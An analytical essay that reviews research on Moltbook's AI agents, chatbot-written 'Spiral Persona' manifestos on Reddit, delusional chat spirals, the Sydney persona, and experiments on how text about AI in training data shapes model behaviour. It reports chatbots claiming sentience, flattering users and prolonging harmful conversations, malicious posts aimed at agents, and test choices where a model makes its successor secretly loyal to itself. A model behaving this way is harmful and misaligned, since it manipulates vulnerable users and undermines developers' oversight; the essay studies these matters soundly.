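The best-known attempt to separate people from agents relies on timing. Moltbook's instructions told OpenClaw agents to check the site every four hours or more. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent will do so whenever they happen to be at the computer. Li measured how uneven an account's timing was with the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

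CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Suppose an agent's posts are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours apart. The average gap is 4.2 hours and the standard deviation is 0.4 hours, so the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is about 0.1. If the gaps are 0.2, 9, 0.3 and 14.5 hours, the average is 6 hours, the standard deviation is about 6.1 hours and the CoV is about 1.0. Dividing by the average lets us compare an agent that posts every four hours with one that posts every twelve.

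Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks and calculated each account's coefficient of variation (CoV) from the gaps between its posts. Comments didn't count, because agents can reply as soon as someone mentions them. Li also excluded gaps of less than a second, which probably came from duplicate posts, and accounts with fewer than five posts. That left 9,838 of 55,932 accounts.

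| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of the 9,838 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

"Human-influenced" can mean that the owner typed the post, asked for it, or ran a script that sent hundreds. The percentages exclude the 82% of accounts that posted too rarely to classify.

### Where the viral posts came from

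Li then searched for the first appearance of six themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each theme, Li examined the timing of posts by the account that first mentioned it, and how far the theme's share of all posts fell after the site shut down for a few days in early February.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Share fell by a factor of | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 | Human-seeded |
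| Crustafarianism, the crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.9 | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5 | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2 | Human-seeded |
| Agents writing about "my human" | Unknown | 3.9 | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6 | Mixed |

A theme counted as human-seeded if the first account to post it had a CoV above 1, or if the theme's share of posts more than halved. The second test assumes that themes fade when people stop promoting them. But "my human" faded more than most, and Li attributes that theme to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today". A theme's share could also fall because viral subjects go out of fashion, or because tens of thousands of new accounts joined during the fortnight.

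The first test has a different weakness. The first post to contain a keyword may not have influenced later posts. Li's keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought it looked like careful human writing, but a language model could easily have produced it.

An agent called Dominus, which Lewis studied using a separate dataset, probably wrote the post about error correction. That same night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. No person types that fast, so software must have submitted the comments. A person could still have asked Dominus to write the post.

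The evidence that people were responsible is better for some of the viral screenshots. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on Moltbook. Checking screenshots this way takes longer than calculating a CoV, but it doesn't depend on assumptions about how agents behave.

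### Why irregular timing is weak evidence

Li couldn't calibrate the thresholds of 0.5 and 1 without accounts known to be run by a person or known to run on their own. Moving the thresholds by 0.1 in either direction didn't change the main patterns, but that doesn't show that they separate the two kinds of account correctly.

Agents that nobody prompts can also post irregularly. They may wake up, read the site and decide not to post. If an agent wakes at even intervals and posts with probability p each time, its CoV over the long run is

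√(1 − p)

An agent that posts on half of its wake-ups therefore has a CoV of about 0.71, which Li would call unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than 75% of its wake-ups. Lewis adds that gaps between posts can be uneven for other reasons, for example because someone closes a laptop or an owner runs out of credit with the model's provider.

These missed wake-ups can't push the CoV above 1 on their own, but the shutdown, which Li put at about 44 hours, can. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for two weeks, except during one 44-hour break, has a CoV of 1.02, so it counts as human-influenced even though no one intervened. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. If the calculation included the shutdown, many of the most reliable agents may be in the wrong group.

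Missing posts cause similar trouble, because each one turns two ordinary gaps into a long one. Li describes the collection as complete, but *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found 356,389 automated messages about a cryptocurrency token on 9 February alone, more than the number of posts Li collected for the whole fortnight.

The accounts that Li called autonomous don't fit the theory very well either. Their median rate was 11.3 posts a day, but an agent that checks the site every four hours visits only six times a day. Posting twice at each visit would make the gaps between posts uneven and raise their coefficient of variation (CoV). Many of these accounts must have been on a faster schedule, which a person's spam script could just as well have followed.

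Li's main evidence that the method works comes from the shutdown. In the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this to mean that accounts run by people had returned first. But the site had reset every agent's access, so owners had to log their agents back in, even agents they then left alone. A quick return shows that the owner was paying attention, but not that the owner wrote the posts.

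The result may also be partly circular. If an account posted before the shutdown and again soon after, the long break counts as one of the gaps between its posts, which makes its timing look irregular. Accounts that joined later don't have this problem.

Li's paper also contradicts itself about what happened. It says in one place that scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and came back before people did, and it gives the overall share of irregular accounts as both 36.9% and 54.8%. The start and end times it gives for the shutdown are nearly 68 hours apart, not 44. Lewis quotes posts from inside that period, and Wiz was still able to edit live posts seven hours after it supposedly began. (Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure and warns that errors may remain.)

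Two other possible signs of human involvement had no significant association with timing. One was content, such as promotional language or phrases that suggest an agent is completing an assigned task. The other was the profile of the owner's X account. Li concludes that each sign captures a different kind of human influence. That is possible, but the result would be the same if timing didn't measure human influence at all.

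The 54.8% figure is therefore not a good estimate of how many accounts people were controlling. Several of these problems would make it too high, but it could also be too low, because an agent that posts at regular intervals can still be following its owner's instructions.

### What owners told their agents to do

In an example from Lewis, an agent called AI-Noon worked for a Muslim household in Singapore, and its setup included Sufi teachings and prayer reminders. On 29 January it described isnād, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings attributed to Muhammad, as an early form of error correction. The agent eudaemon_0, whose job was to build a security tool for its owner, adopted the idea as a way to check whether software was safe. Other agents then used the word in more than 4,600 posts and comments.

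A person is very unlikely to have written all this. Nearly half of eudaemon_0's comments came less than five seconds after the one before. But the religious vocabulary came from one family's settings, and eudaemon_0's focus on security matched the work its owner had given it. Someone who saw only the posts might mistakenly conclude that agents take up Islamic scholarship without human direction.

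Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 agent owners in July and August 2026 and surveyed another 53. All of these owners' agents had posted on a fairly regular schedule, so a timing test should find little human influence in this group.

The owners heavily influenced their agents. Of the 53 surveyed, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds did so at least once a week. Just over half had supplied their own material, and 45% had given the agent a persona.

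In the interviews, one owner described having his agent focus on whether people could afford food, then broadening its subject to finance when its replies became repetitive. Another gave his agent theology, slug biology and a religion he had invented. A third used his agent for promotion and cared little what it posted, as long as the posts earned points on the site and nobody marked them as spam.

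Other owners tried not to direct their agents. One talked to his agent at length about books and culture but avoided giving it a narrow task, because he was "looking for something weird to happen". The owner who had supplied the invented religion was surprised by themes he had never mentioned to the agent. So the agents did add something of their own, but it would be hard to separate from what their owners contributed.

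Lai and colleagues chose most of these owners because their agents' posts were unusually varied or distinctive, so owners who set up an agent and forgot about it are probably underrepresented. All 11 interviewees were men, and most worked in technology. Moltbook doesn't record whether an owner drafted or edited a post, so the study couldn't measure how often that happened.

Feng and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that agents' declared interests have little effect on what they do. They compared agents' posts with their public profiles. Only 5.8% of posts matched the profile closely, by a standard that 5% of randomly paired posts and profiles would also meet. But a public profile is not the same as the private instructions in SOUL.md. An agent with a profile about poetry will post about cryptocurrency if its owner tells it to, and this would look like the agent drifting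 from its own character.

### When researchers count human behaviour as AI behaviour

Many studies of Moltbook assume that the agents acted alone. Feng and colleagues write that humans "can only observe passively". De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, call the site "exclusively populated by AI agents" and report that activity there shows many of the statistical patterns found in human communities. The similarity may reflect how AI agents behave, but some of it could come from people posting as agents.

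Human posts can distort data on rare behaviour far more than data on common behaviour. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and a few thousand human comments would hardly change that. But hostility to humans appeared in only 0.43% of posts before the shutdown. If people wrote all of those posts and no others, more than 99% of the posts would be genuine, but the dataset would still be completely misleading about the behaviour that worries people most.

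Cha and Kim looked for posts that made strong claims on behalf of AI agents as a group, for example about their rights or about threats to them. Only 26 of 227 authors made any, and two authors made 44% of them. If one of those two was a person, or had an owner who told it to campaign for AI rights, much of the apparent group identity would be that person's work. Cha and Kim say they can't verify that every account is non-human.

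Even an agent whose owner never gave it an instruction was prompted to some extent. Lewis found that OpenClaw's default SOUL.md file opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Moltbook's instructions also suggested discussing life as an agent. When an agent with these files wonders in public who it is, it is roughly following them. This behavior is still useful information about the model, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do without the files.

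It is also a mistake to dismiss everything on Moltbook as a hoax, because that means ignoring whatever the agents really did, including anything dangerous. For some purposes, it doesn't matter much who wrote a post. An agent that obeys a malicious post does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it. 10a Labs judged that 1.5% of 228,684 posts were malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords or to get agents to run harmful commands.

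Who wrote the posts matters more once they leave the site. Feng and colleagues built their collection of over a million posts by combining ten datasets already public on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. A developer can add such a collection to a web corpus as a sample of how AI agents talk to each other. A manifesto written by a person would then be included as an example of AI conduct, with nothing to mark it as human writing. Whether such text changes how later models behave is a separate question.

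Researchers could get cleaner evidence by running their own agents. They could leave some with only the default files, give others a persona, and have people prompt a third group at odd hours, then post from all of them and keep the logs. This would show how much of the famous behaviour appears when nobody asks for it. It would also give researchers a set of accounts for which they know whether a person prompted each post, which Li lacked.

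## Users who posted a chatbot's manifestos to the web

In 2025, some ChatGPT users posted long chatbot-written texts on Reddit, from their own accounts and on the chatbot's behalf. This was roughly the reverse of Moltbook, where people could write posts that readers took for an AI's. The stated aim of many of these texts was to get into the training data of future models. The fullest account is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published on the forum LessWrong in September 2025.

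### Seeds, spores and manifestos

In the typical case, someone with an ordinary Reddit account reported in April 2025 that their ChatGPT had "awakened". In May they introduced its persona on forums about AI sentience, writing a few lines of their own above a long statement by the chatbot about its consciousness. Users called a person and their chatbot's persona a "dyad". The person gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests, and by July the chatbot was writing almost all of their comments, including long exchanges with other users' personas. Lopez warns that the timing varied a lot and that the month-by-month order is partly a storytelling device.

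The texts are full of spirals, recursion, flames and alchemical symbols, so Lopez calls the characters in them Spiral Personas. Around June, many users began projects with their chatbot, which produced:

- seeds, which are short prompts for bringing out a similar persona in anyone's chatbot
- spores, which are stored descriptions of one particular persona, so that a new chat or another company's model can continue it
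- manifestos, which are long treatises on consciousness and spirals
- appeals for AI rights
- websites, subreddits and chat servers for sharing all of this

Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced a persona of this kind.

A developer who adds these pages to a web corpus will have a record that a Reddit user posted them, but not that a chatbot wrote most of the words. The user may have written the account's 2024 posts themselves, but almost none of the text posted in July 2025.

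### What a search of Reddit can show

Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, by hand, avoiding AI help in case a model sabotaged the research. In later comments, Lopez mentioned 115 recorded cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The search couldn't find people who had similar conversations but never posted them. Even 10,000 cases would be about one in 50,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users that spring.

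The evidence on causes is mostly about timing. Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, then a surge at the start of April. ChatGPT's update of 27 March is therefore a more likely cause than its new memory feature of 10 April or the sycophantic update later that month, since both came after the surge began. But one popular seed on a busy forum could also have started the surge.

Lopez also lists traits that seemed to predict who was affected, including heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. Lopez had no comparison group, and a search for posts about spirals and awakening will naturally find people interested in mysticism.

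Intent is the hardest thing to judge, because Lopez found few full transcripts that could show whether the chatbot proposed a manifesto or the user asked for it. Lopez argues that the same themes arose independently in most cases, since users were upset to find that others had "their" ideas. But nearly all of those users had talked to the same model, GPT-4o, and some had started from shared seeds. Lopez considers several readings, including a deliberate takeover attempt, but thinks it most likely that the harm is largely unplanned and that the personas are typically not malicious.

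### Parasites, believers and natural selection

Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it harms its user and leads the user to spread it. In a reply to Lopez's post, one reader objected that this leaves out what the users believe. The reader argued that someone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble has an obvious reason to publish its appeals, which makes the behaviour misguided altruism. The reader compared Lopez's approach to an account of Christianity that describes it as a text that infects people and doesn't mention that Christians think it is true.

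Lopez answered that a user's good motives don't make the relationship harmless, and that many users also acted out of an inflated self-importance that the chatbot had encouraged. The reader and Lopez can both be right, because the reader's account better explains why people posted, while Lopez is concerned with what the relationship did to them.

Raymond Douglas develops the analogy in *Persona Parasitology*, arguing that what spreads is a pattern of text and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly even if the pattern behind it does harm. How much harm a pattern can do depends on how it spreads. A persona in a long private relationship needs a user who can still function, but one that spreads through training data only needs somebody to upload its manifesto.

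Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear for different routes of transmission, and that habits such as seeking continuity would outlast the spirals and symbols. If everything still looked the same in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. Checking these predictions would require a new survey like Lopez's.

One commenter rejects the evolutionary part altogether. Natural selection needs copies that inherit small errors, some of which spread better than others. Developers produce models by gradient descent, and copies of a model's weights are exact. This is a good argument that the models themselves don't evolve this way, but it doesn't refute Douglas's claim, because users do copy, edit and abandon pieces of text.

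It is less clear that seeds pass on much information. If GPT-4o produced the same talk of spirals whatever the wording of the seed, edits to the seed would make no difference, and selection could not favor one version over another. Another reader of Douglas's post offers the simpler explanation that vaguely spiritual prose is common in training data and appeals strongly to some users, so a model trained for approval learns to write it.

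Events after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 give this explanation some support. Lopez saw the activity decline noticeably that month, even though OpenAI brought the model back within days. By December, only about half of the tracked accounts were still active. The decline should have been smaller if the pattern moved easily between models.

### What private conversations add

Lopez mostly saw what users chose to publish. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the private chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm. A Gemini model checked the messages for 28 features, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a sample of 560 judgements.

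The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages, and did so at least once in all but one of the logs. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. Conversations continued more than 50% longer after such a claim than after other messages. Users' and chatbots' messages may have reinforced each other, though intimacy could explain both the claims and the longer conversations.

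One participant asked the chatbot for a "ritualistic" message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another, revising it along the way. The message was effectively a spore, though in this case the user had requested it. The chatbot told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

Moore and colleagues recruited many of their participants from a support group and left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary users. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and there were too few with GPT-5 to compare the two. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, includes some testers' impressions of both models. One tester reported that GPT-4o claimed consciousness and told the user "stay with me". Another found that GPT-5 calmed the user down, but a third thought at first that its elaborate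 language was reinforcing the delusion.

### Sydney in later models

*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) raises the worry that the most captivating of these texts will enter training data and lead later models to produce similar ones, unsettling more people. A partial precedent is Sydney, a persona that emerged by accident in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and became famous for its strange attitude to people. Microsoft changed Bing within weeks, but transcripts, blog posts and news stories about Sydney stayed online.

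Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, had 12 models write animal fables, many of them as hidden metaphors for relations between humans and AI. Each model wrote fables with no system prompt, with Bing's leaked original prompt, and with only the words "You are Sydney". Six topics and 21 pairs of animals brought the total to 4,536 texts, minus some refusals.

In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted only with "You are Sydney" and wrote strings of nearly identical phrases, as the original Sydney often had. Milička and Bednářová think the original did this because of a badly chosen setting for picking words that newer models don't share. If they are right, Claude probably learned the pattern from text by or about Sydney.

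A single example can't show how common this is, and people unfamiliar with Bing also use repetition in fables. The paper introduces the corpus and leaves the measurements to others. A useful comparison would be with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are also in the corpus. They belong to the generation of models that Sydney ran on, so the prompt should affect their output much less.

A prompt as short as "You are Sydney" works only because the model has already learned how Sydney behaves. But a model that can play Sydney on request doesn't necessarily behave like Sydney at other times.

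### Pretraining on text about AI

More seriously, text about AI may change how a model behaves when nobody asks it to play a part. Nostalgebraist argued this in an essay on the "void", and Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile machines. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

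The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any training as an assistant.

| Training text | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
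| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. Tice and colleagues had generated thousands of documents for each covered question, but the bad examples raised the rate by only six points on those questions and not at all on others.

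All four models then went through the same training as assistants. With a system prompt that called for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with good examples chose the misaligned option on 9% of the covered questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because a model can more easily learn to avoid behaviour it has already seen described.

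The Spiral manifestos make up a much smaller share of training data. If 10,000 people each posted 50,000 words, the total would be roughly 700 million tokens. That is 0.007% of a ten-trillion-token corpus, about 1/140 of the 1% share in this experiment. However, the share may be the wrong measure. *Persona Parasitology* mentions research on data poisoning in which the amount of poisoned data needed didn't grow with the size of the corpus. Such experiments usually train a model to respond to a rare trigger, which is more like "You are Sydney" than like a change in the model's normal character.

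### What later training leaves in place

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same synthetic documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the good examples, another on the same number of bad ones and a third on neither, then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code. On Tice's questions, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In most tests of chat behaviour, the copies trained on good and bad examples performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the averages didn't differ significantly.

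OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so a released model would have had further training. OpenAI suggests documents of either kind may simply make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. That would also fit the odd result for bad examples in the smaller models.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show that a small amount of later training can override what a model has read. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for choosing ships' crews, then on 8,192 examples in which the crew that fit the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit conflicted in a test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The resulting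 model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

The documents a model trains on early affect it most when later training leaves a question open. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values depending on the documents they had trained on beforehand. A manifesto on Reddit reaches a model at the earliest stage of training, and the developer controls all the later stages, so the manifesto would be most likely to affect behaviour that the developer never thought to train.

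### When models learn from earlier models

Even a weak effect could matter if it grew with each generation of models. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave a model one of seven traits by training it on a small set of examples, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process.

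The traits were a mystical warmth called "bliss", misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, contempt for humanity and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. The bliss examples use the language of the Spiral Personas, including flames, dyads and a Spiral that "sees all".

GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed its trait, on a scale up to 100. A trait counted as amplified if, in some cycle j from the fourth onwards,

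s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed) ≥ 15

where s is the score, Mⱼ is the model after cycle j and M_seed is the first model with the trait.

| How each new model learned | Traits tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy imitated the last model's chat answers | All seven | Mostly steady or fading |
| Fresh copy imitated the last model's documents | Bliss, misalignment, Nvidia pessimism | Amplified in 12 of 270 trials |
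| Last model continued training, with its own answers preferred to the original model's | Bliss, optimism, misalignment, contempt for humanity | Often amplified, sometimes to an extreme |
| Fresh copy trained on the same kind of preferences | The same four | Mostly not amplified |

Imitation did not reliably amplify traits. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. With more data, bliss could persist for at least 20 cycles without growing. When traits grew, the text usually became incoherent, and one "lucky" model eventually wrote almost only emojis.

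Continual preference training was the exception because each round pushed the same model further from its starting point. That resembles a company repeatedly updating a chatbot on users' ratings more than it resembles a new model being trained on Reddit. The document trials are the closest match for the web route, and their results are fairly reassuring. But they used small models and very little data, and Roe and colleagues scored each trait with only 12 questions.

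The experiment also left out the users. Each model trained on whatever the last one wrote, but people choose which chatbot texts to post, and few will post a recipe as eagerly as a manifesto. Suppose a share x of a chatbot's output is in a certain persona, users are k times as likely to post that output as the rest, and chatbots wrote a share a of the next corpus. The persona's share of that corpus is then

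a × kx / (kx + 1 − x)

With x = 1%, k = 10 and a = 5%, users' choices raise the persona's share of chatbot text from 1% to about 9%, but text by people dilutes this to 0.46% of the corpus. If the next model wrote in the persona as often as its corpus did, a rare persona would spread only if k were greater than 1/a, which is 20 here, and it could never exceed 5% of the corpus. A developer's later training would normally reduce it further. If chatbots wrote half of the corpus, however, users would need to be only slightly more than twice as likely to post the persona's texts as other chatbot texts for it to spread.

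### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse, a general problem with training models on earlier models' output. Rare material disappears first because each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's output. If one document in 1,000 has an unusual feature and the next model is trained on 1,000 random documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them has it. A model trained without the feature is unlikely to produce it, so later models' training data will probably lack it too.

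That experiment doesn't closely match how developers build models, because they keep the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the original data alongside the new can prevent collapse. The unusual document then stays in the training data in every round. By 2026 the debate was mostly about the conditions under which training on model output does harm. Roe and colleagues cite two papers from that year in which training a model on its own output improved the results under certain conditions.

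Loss of variety and the spread of one persona are different problems. Collapse reduces variety, so it would tend to erase Spiral text along with other uncommon writing. The persona would spread only if something favoured it, such as users posting it more than other text or ratings rewarding it. A corpus could also contain more Spiral text every year without the rest of it becoming less varied.

The remedies differ too. Keeping the original data protects variety but leaves the manifestos in the corpus. Lopez recommends removing them, which would not protect variety. Removal should be fairly easy at first, because alchemical triangles are a good sign of these personas, but Douglas expects filtering to select for versions without the known signs. A simple filter for the symbols would also remove Lopez's own post, because it contains a table of them.
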